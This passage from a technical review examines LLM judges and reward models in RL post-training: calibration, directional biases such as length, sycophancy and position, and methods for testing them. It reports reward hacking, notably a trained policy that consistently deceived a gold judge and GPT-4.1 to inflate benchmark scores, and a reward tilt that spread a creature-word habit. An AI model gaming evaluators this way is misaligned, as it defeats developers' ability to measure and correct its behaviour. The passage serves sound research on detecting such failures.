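In the calibration set, 36 percent of the answers were correct. On a set with 70 percent correct, a stated probability of 50 percent should become about 80 percent, so the judge would be underconfident. On a set with 17 percent correct, it should become about 27 percent, so the judge would be overconfident.

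Something like the second case happened when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy for 50 steps on 1,758 hard problems, each of which the starting model had solved at most three times in eight attempts. FxAI-DM gave the policy's answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17 percent were. The policy scored 74.1 percent on MATH500, compared with 75.3 percent after training on the answer key for the same problems, a difference that is also within the noise.

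Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the weaker result to overconfidence, but this run also used a different reward. It combined the probability of a correct final answer with partial credit for the steps before the first error. Correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a difference of 0.32, compared with 1 under the answer key. If the judge had overrated every answer by the same amount, the error would have cancelled out. The judge also gave 35 percent of the correct answers a probability below one half. Lowering its probabilities to match the true rate would reduce its ECE but wouldn't help it identify those answers as correct.

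Neither run showed signs that the policy was exploiting the judge. In the hard-problem run, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9 to 10 percent, whereas it rose to nearly 100 percent in some controlled runs with planted errors. But each result comes from a single run on mathematics alone, and the judge was about 15 times larger than the policy. A larger policy, or one trained for longer, might still learn to exploit the judge.

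### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for up to 1,200 steps in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, and the results were much worse. The tasks were general instructions without checkable answers, so the researchers used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for ground truth. This "gold-standard" judge scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges on its scores, then used those judges to train the policies. The gold-standard judge also scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

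The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. All the smaller judges trained on answers from a pool of other models, not from the policies they would later score.

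The table shows how closely several judges agreed with the gold judge before policy training, alongside how the gold judge's scores for the trained policies changed. An agreement score of 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with grading rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
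| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Every training judge eventually gave its policies scores close to the maximum of 9. When the judge didn't use reasoning, the gold judge's scores for those policies fell at the same time. By the gold judge's standard, these judges had become badly overconfident, although the best of them had agreed with it closely on a fixed test set. Neither larger judges nor a penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented the decline, though larger judges delayed it.

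The gold judge also gave high scores to the policies trained with reasoning judges. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of these policies, they found that it consistently used a strategy that deceived the gold judge. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the Arena-Hard benchmark. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6 percent on the benchmark's creative writing section, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent. Both judges therefore gave high scores that didn't reflect better answers, even though the gold judge's scores and reasoning had shaped the policy's training only indirectly and GPT-4.1 had no part in it.

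For policies trained on reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster. Agnihotri and Kapoor stopped after 100 steps, too early to see such a change. Their experiment and Liu and colleagues' differ in too many ways to attribute the opposite results to calibration. Agnihotri and Kapoor used mathematics problems, which have definite answers, and a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. The main runs with the gold judge had no such penalty. Liu and colleagues also measured agreement, not whether the judges' probabilities matched frequencies.

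### The goblin habit in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. An even larger increase with GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation.

The habit was concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

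OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature-word outputs higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined, but OpenAI doesn't give the size of this reward tilt. The tilt alone doesn't establish a bias in the strict sense, because creature metaphors may really be more playful. OpenAI reports nothing about the reward's calibration, so we can't tell from this case whether a calibrated reward was responsible.

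A calibration test on Nerdy responses might also have missed the most troublesome part, which was that other responses mentioned goblins more often too. During training, these mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them, even though the reward applied only when the instructions were present. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. Outputs from reinforcement learning also became examples for later supervised training, which could reinforce the habit. The supervised data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and the investigators found similar habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

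OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from training data. But it had already started training GPT-5.5, which used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 even though GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these words in Codex, its coding product.

A laboratory experiment reproduced the first part of this pattern. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers added a preference for certain words to a judge and compared its scores with those of a clean judge. On both datasets, the biased judge's scores kept rising while the clean judge's scores fell or leveled off. Some of the affected models lost little on general benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, so these benchmarks could miss the change.

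Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) suggest how such a habit might spread in *Wrong the Same Way*. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each problem. Before training, about 13 percent of the rewarded answers were wrong. After training, that share averaged 2.5 percent when the verifier accepted a different wrong answer on each problem, and 16 percent when it accepted the same wrong answer on all of them. The 16 percent average depends heavily on one of ten runs, but at three times the learning rate the share rose in all ten.

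The number of problems on which the judge accepted the same wrong answer mattered because the problems shared the model's parameters. Each time the judge accepts that answer on one problem, its probability rises on the others, and each rejection lowers it. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own parameters. In ChatGPT, creature words may have spread because the rewards for other settings rarely penalized them, but this is conjecture, since OpenAI doesn't report how those rewards scored the words.

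### Recalibrating during training

Developers can repeat the calibration during training, using labels for the policy's current answers. If they adjust only the score, this can keep the judge's ECE low throughout training without changing the direction in which the policy moves. When the policy pads 75 percent of its answers, recalibration changes the padding judge's scores from 0.8 and 0.2 to about 0.73 and 0.11. This slightly widens the gap between the scores and raises the reward tilt toward padding from 0.120 to 0.123. As the policy approaches padding every answer, the tilt approaches 0.133.

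Retraining the judge can change which answers it prefers. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new human comparisons after each round of training, update the reward model and train the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeating this process narrowed the gap between the reward and true preferences, though the gains diminished. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that started from other points often failed to recover from early exploitation of the reward model, so correcting the judge later may not undo what the policy has already learned.

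Ackermann and colleagues avoid new labels by giving the old ones different weights. Each comparison between a preferred answer $a$ and a rejected answer $b$ gets the weight

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(b)}{\pi_0(a)\,\pi_0(b)}$$

when the reward model retrains. If both answers have become three times as probable, for example, their comparison counts nine times as much. In tests on summarization and chatbot tasks, this produced better policies than standard RLHF. But large weights make the result depend on a few comparisons, and no weighting can correct an error that affects only answers absent from the old data.

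In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), the judge predicts how much a proposed experiment will improve a language model. Between stretches of training, the researchers run some of the judge's highest-rated proposals and add the real results to the records it uses to make predictions. This concentrates expensive checks on the proposals that training is about to reinforce. By contrast, *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model using the policy's outputs, without new labels. Part of that method is also called calibration, but it matches predictions to the reward model's own average score, which can be wrong.

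Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which answers developers should label when they can afford only a few. Let $h$ be the true reward, $r$ the recalibrated one, and $\rho$ the distribution from which the labeled answers come. They prove that training on $r$ instead of $h$ lowers the true value of the penalized objective by at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\; K(\rho)\; \operatorname{Var}_{\rho}(h - r).$$

The variance measures the judge's remaining error on answers like those developers labeled, ignoring any constant error. The coverage factor $K(\rho)$ is the largest ratio between an answer's probability under a policy that training might produce and its probability under $\rho$, the distribution of labeled answers. If the labeled answers come from the starting policy, the variance can be tiny while the coverage factor is enormous, because training can make a rare answer common.

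Envelope sampling collects calibration data for answers the policy may give after training. It optimizes a policy against the uncorrected judge and labels answers from that policy, giving extra weight to the less probable ones. The theory assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, which developers usually can't verify.

The researchers tested envelope sampling on clinical notes and on trivia questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For the notes, a language model rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labeled examples, and a second model served as the standard of quality. For the trivia, the judge favored answers that agreed with the user, and each of up to 256 labels corrected the judge's score for one answer. The table compares labels drawn from the starting policy with labels chosen by envelope sampling.

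| | Before training | Labels from the starting policy | Labels from envelope sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality of notes, from 0 to 1 | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Wrong answers to trivia questions | 3.1% | Above 33% | 2.1% |

The rubric rewarded notes for documenting vital signs, so the judge overrated notes that invented them. Only 1.6 percent of the starting policy's notes had three or more invented vital signs, so a random sample of eight notes would include no such note about 88 percent of the time. In the trivia experiment, labeling every possible answer took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 from the starting policy.

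Both corrections used information beyond the judge's score. Rewriting a rubric can change how the judge scores a whole kind of answer, and correcting the score of a specific answer can reverse its rank. But the trivia correction didn't improve the judge's scoring of answers without labels, so it would be impractical for open-ended tasks.

Which errors are repaired can matter more than how many. In the multiplication experiments, two repairs to the verifier that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. Li and colleagues recommend starting with wrong answers that the model already gives on many prompts. For live training runs, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends looking for answers with unusually high rewards but weak independent support, which are natural candidates for new labels.

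New labels help only if their source doesn't make the same error as the judge. If Liu and colleagues had recalibrated their reasoning judges during training with new labels from gpt-oss-120b, many of those labels would have matched the judges' high scores, because the policy's strategy also got undeserved high scores from that model.

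## How to test a judge for both properties

A calibration test needs the judge's probabilities and the true outcomes. A test for directional bias also needs the features of each answer and the prompt it responds to. Both tests need outcomes from an independent source, such as an answer key or careful expert review.

### Reliability diagrams and proper scores

A reliability diagram plots how often answers are good against the probability the judge gave them. A calibrated judge's curve follows the diagonal. Where the curve lies below the diagonal, the judge overrates answers with that score.

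The usual way to draw a reliability diagram is to sort the scores into bins, but the choice of bins can change the curve. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew the diagram for one set of rain forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got drastically different curves. They recommend isotonic regression, which sets the bins automatically. They also add a band around the diagonal, which they compute by simulating outcomes from the stated probabilities many times and redrawing the curve each time. A calibrated judge's curve is unlikely to leave this band.

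The same method separates miscalibration from resolution in a proper score, as in Siegert's decomposition. Isotonic regression fits chance variation as well as real miscalibration, so even a perfectly calibrated judge appears somewhat miscalibrated in a small sample.

Many judges do well on this test. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) used human comparisons to fit the conversion from scores to probabilities, then checked eight language-model judges. Seven had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06 or less. The eighth, Qwen3.5-27B, was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.10. Calibration also depends on how the probabilities are obtained. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found an average error per bin of 0.12 when GPT-5 was asked to state a probability, compared with 0.27 when probabilities were taken from the model's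 output tokens.

The diagram can't reveal a bias that cancels among answers with the same score. The padding judge's two points lie exactly on the diagonal.

### Residuals by feature and confidence

To find such a bias, developers can choose features in advance, record which answers have them, and average the residuals for each combination of feature and confidence level. The averages for the padding judge are as follows.

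| Judge's score | Padded answers | Plain answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.13 | +0.20 |
| 0.2 | −0.20 | +0.13 |

The signs show the direction of the bias, so negative residuals mean that the judge overrates padded answers at both scores. Separating the confidence levels, as CaLLM does, stops errors at high and low scores from canceling out. Best-of-N mostly selects high-scoring answers, so overrating them does more harm than overrating low-scoring ones.

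This test covers only the listed features, and it doesn't establish that a feature causes the error. For example, long answers may be more common on prompts that are difficult for the judge.

It also takes many labels. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average residual of size $\delta$, using a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the number of independent labeled answers needed is about

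$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the residuals. For a calibrated judge that gives only scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. Detecting a 5-point error over all answers therefore takes $7.84 \times 0.16 / 0.0025 \approx 500$ labels. If the error affects only a group holding 10 percent of the data, a random sample has to be ten times as large to include 500 answers from that group.

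| Error to detect | Labeled answers needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points, over all answers | 500 |
| 5 points, in a group holding 10% of a random sample | 5,000 |
| 5 points, in that group at one of two equally common scores | 10,000 |
| The group's 5-point error, from the overall average alone | 50,000 |

The last figure is so large because the group's error moves the overall average by only half a point, assuming the other answers' residuals average zero. If errors in the other answers offset the group's error, the problem won't show up in the overall average, no matter how many labels are collected.

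Developers who can easily recognize the feature can label only answers that have it, which brings the number of labels back to 500. Testing 20 features instead of one nearly doubles the number of labels needed per group, because avoiding false alarms requires a stricter threshold. Several answers to the same prompt provide less information than the same number of answers to different prompts. Landesberg allows for this by resampling whole prompts when computing confidence intervals.

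### Pairs that differ in one feature

A more direct way to isolate a feature's effect is to rewrite an answer so that only this feature changes, then compare the judge's two scores. If the rewrite doesn't affect quality, any consistent difference in scores is a bias, and nobody has to label the answers as good or bad.

However, language models rarely change only one thing when they rewrite an answer. Suppose a judge's score doesn't depend on tone but is 0.3 points higher for answers without typos. A model asked to make a gloomy answer cheerful may also fix its typos, so the score rises by 0.3 and the judge appears to reward cheerfulness. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting twice. It turns the cheerful version back into a gloomy one and compares the scores of the two rewrites. Neither contains typos, so the difference is zero, as it should be. The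 method assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the feature's own effect.

A test should also count changed verdicts in both directions. Zhou and colleagues added a misleading feature to each comparison, usually by rewriting the answers, and reported the share of correct verdicts that became wrong. For the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, this share was 11.4 percent. But 288 correct verdicts became wrong and 243 wrong ones became correct, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.056$). For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the numbers were 1,087 and 118, which is clear evidence of a directional bias. These counts combine several kinds of bias, so opposite preferences may partly cancel out.

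Accuracy on the original comparisons is a poor substitute for this test. Another reward model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, was as accurate as the Skywork model before the changes (83 percent), but 23.3 percent of its correct verdicts became wrong after them.

A paired test measures how a judge responds to a feature, but not whether the feature deserves credit. A list, for example, may make a recipe easier to follow. Deciding whether the feature deserves credit requires human judgments or ground truth for the same pairs.

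### Five biases measured against human preferences

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, makes this comparison for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The researchers used the double-rewriting method to make 100 pairs of answers for each feature. Three people chose the better answer in each pair by majority vote. The researchers tested four reward models and three language-model judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

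It reports two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the answer with more of the feature. "Miscalibration" is the share in which the judge's choice differs from the human majority's. The second measure doesn't use the judge's stated probabilities, so a judge could have a high rate of "miscalibration" and still be calibrated in the forecasting sense, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

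The judges preferred the answer with more of the tested feature in over 60 percent of pairs and disagreed with people in about 40 percent. But a 50 percent preference rate isn't always the right standard. The reward models preferred the answer with more jargon in 47.5 percent of pairs, which looks neutral, but people preferred it in only 20.9 percent. The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1 percent of pairs, compared with 33.7 percent for people. Their largest skew was toward structured answers, which they preferred in 89.5 percent of pairs, but people preferred these about as often.

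Disagreement also differs from directional bias. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the judge prefers the answer with more of the feature, and $b$ the share in which only people do. Disagreement is $a + b$, while the gap between the judge's skew and people's is $a - b$. On sycophancy, the reward models disagreed with people in 40.6 percent of pairs, but their skew was only slightly lower than people's, so their errors went in both directions about equally often. The language-model judges, by contrast, preferred the more sycophantic answer in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, compared with about 50 percent for people.

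The researchers then tried to repair the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and trained the models to keep preferring the other answer. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| | Skew | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
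| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and scores on the RewardBench benchmark barely changed. The repair clearly helped with jargon and vagueness. For the other three features, 100 pairs are too few to tell whether agreement improved or worsened. The researchers attribute the increases in disagreement for structure and sycophancy to overcorrection, since the reward models hadn't favored these features more than people did. They didn't train a policy on the repaired models.

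### Swapped presentation order

For judges that compare two answers, the simplest paired test is to present the same answers in both orders. If a judge picks the first position both times, or the second both times, its verdicts are inconsistent. The difference between the number of pairs where it always picks the first position and the number where it always picks the second measures position bias, and the sum of the two measures inconsistency.

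A judge can have little position bias and still be inconsistent. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 judges on comparisons in seven languages. Qwen3-32B chose the first position in both orders 4.9 percent of the time and the second 5.7 percent, so it had almost no net preference. But only 68.1 percent of its verdicts, including ties, stayed the same when the order was swapped. By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second position in *BayesJudge*. Of the 908 comparisons on which its verdicts were inconsistent, it chose the second position in both orders in 794 and the first in one.

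The reversal rate alone can sometimes rule out random error. Suppose a judge has no position bias and picks the answer it considers better with probability $p$, independently in each order. It then reverses its choice with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) use this limit to test four judges. Gemma 2 reversed its choice on 78.8 percent of pairs. Random error can't explain that rate, but picking the first answer 88 percent of the time regardless of content would produce it. Llama 3.1 reversed on 47.3 percent, which could be random error, position bias or both. On one set of long answers in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 reversed on 55.6 percent, slightly above the limit.

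Position bias is hard to rule out with a small sample. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, which was statistically significant, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 (59 percent), which was not. GPT-4.1-mini may still be biased, because a test would need about 240 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rate of 59 percent.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't test for bias toward length, tone or any other feature that stays with the answer, which are the features a policy can learn to produce.

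### Errors that look like bias

A judge that often errs can appear biased when it isn't, if the test counts only errors in one direction. For example, several earlier studies of self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favor its own answers, measured how often a judge chose its own answer when another model's was better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that these are questions the judge answered badly, so it is also likely to misjudge other models' answers to them. A judge that guessed at random on such questions would choose its own worse answer half the time, and the test would count each of those choices as self-preference.

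Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a baseline. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, kept the better answer unchanged, and had the judge choose again. Only the extra probability the judge gives its own wrong answer, compared with the other model's, counts as self-preference. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 32.9 percent, 4.7 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 54.1 percent, 20 points more than it gave other models'.

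They applied the baseline to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in total. Only 51 percent of the earlier examples, each a judge tested on one dataset, remained statistically significant. By the paper's main estimate, just 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. (The abstract describes the other 89.6 percent differently, as belonging to the examples that stayed significant, but the main text and conclusion attribute it to the judges' general difficulty with these questions.)

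A judge may still be biased even if its measured self-preference loses statistical significance. Qwen2.5-7B favored its own wrong answers by 9.4 points on the mathematics problems, but there were only 29 of them, and the result narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.051$). The baseline also matches answers by whether they are wrong but doesn't account for how convincing they are. If other models' wrong answers are more convincing than the judge's own, the baseline will hide some real self-preference.

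During training, a judge's random guesses on hard questions mostly weaken its signal, while real self-preference would push the policy toward the judge's own style.

Differences in answer quality can be misleading in a similar way. Awuni and colleagues studied whether judges favor models from their own family. Strong models win more often under every judge, so comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others confuses bias with quality. This measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers, and it made Qwen look strongly biased (0.160) and Yi unbiased (−0.004). When the researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 0.076.

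A test for length bias needs a similar baseline. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose the longer answer 64.9 percent of the time on average, and human annotators chose it 60.2 percent of the time. The gap is 4.7 points, compared with the 15 points that an even-split baseline would suggest. When rating overall quality, judges chose the longer answer more often than people did by 9.1 points if one answer was at least twice as long as the other, and no more often if the lengths were within 25 percent of each other.

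### Reward tilt and best-of-N

The tests so far measure a judge's errors. To predict how those errors will affect a policy, developers can measure the reward tilt on each prompt, as Shapira and colleagues did for sycophancy. The tilt is the difference in average reward between answers that show the behavior and answers that don't. The answers should come from the policy itself. Comparing the tilt with the same difference in ground-truth scores shows whether the judge's preference is justified.

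The tilt reliably predicts only the direction of early training, and it can't be computed on prompts where every answer has the feature or none does.

Pooling answers from different prompts can overstate how well a judge picks the best answer to a given prompt. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 over all answers, but at only 0.27 within prompts. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, since some tended to get better answers than others. Choosing the top-scoring answer to each prompt achieved 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. Ties were part of the problem, because the judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave the same score to both answers in two thirds of the pairs. In a separate test with two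 answers per prompt, having the judge compare the answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement from 21 to 61 percent.

A best-of-N sweep shows how a judge's choices change as selection pressure increases. Developers draw a large batch of answers per prompt, have the judge pick the best of 1, 4, 16 and 64 of them, and plot against N the winners' average score, their true quality, and the share that have each feature. If the score keeps rising while quality falls, a policy trained against the judge would learn to exploit it. If quality holds steady while one feature becomes much more common, the judge has a directional bias that accuracy alone would miss.

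The sweep includes only answers that the starting policy already gives reasonably often. A type of answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in fewer than 1 percent of batches of 64, but reinforcement learning can make it common over many updates.

### Labels from the current policy

Developers therefore need to repeat the tests during training on a random sample of the policy's latest answers. A change in the mix of answers can expose errors that used to cancel among answers with the same feature, as well as among those with the same score, as Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*. Let $e$ be the judge's probability minus the true one, $x$ a feature, and $w$ the ratio of a case's new frequency to its old one. Then

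$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e\,x] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[e\,x] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[(w - 1)\,e\,x].$$

Du and colleagues derive this for the selection of comparisons to label, but it applies to any change in the data. Suppose a judge overrates long answers about code by 10 points and underrates other long answers by 10 points. If the two kinds are equally common, the judge has no average error on long answers. If training raises the share of long answers that are about code to 80 percent, the judge overrates long answers by 6 points on average, even though it scores each answer the same as before.

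Developers should label a random sample of the policy's answers, or correct for how they chose the sample. Labeling only the highest-scoring answers is a good way to find exploits, but it overstates how much the judge overrates the policy's answers as a whole. Random samples can miss rare exploits. If an exploit appears in 1 of every 1,000 answers, a random sample of 500 has only a 39 percent chance of including it.
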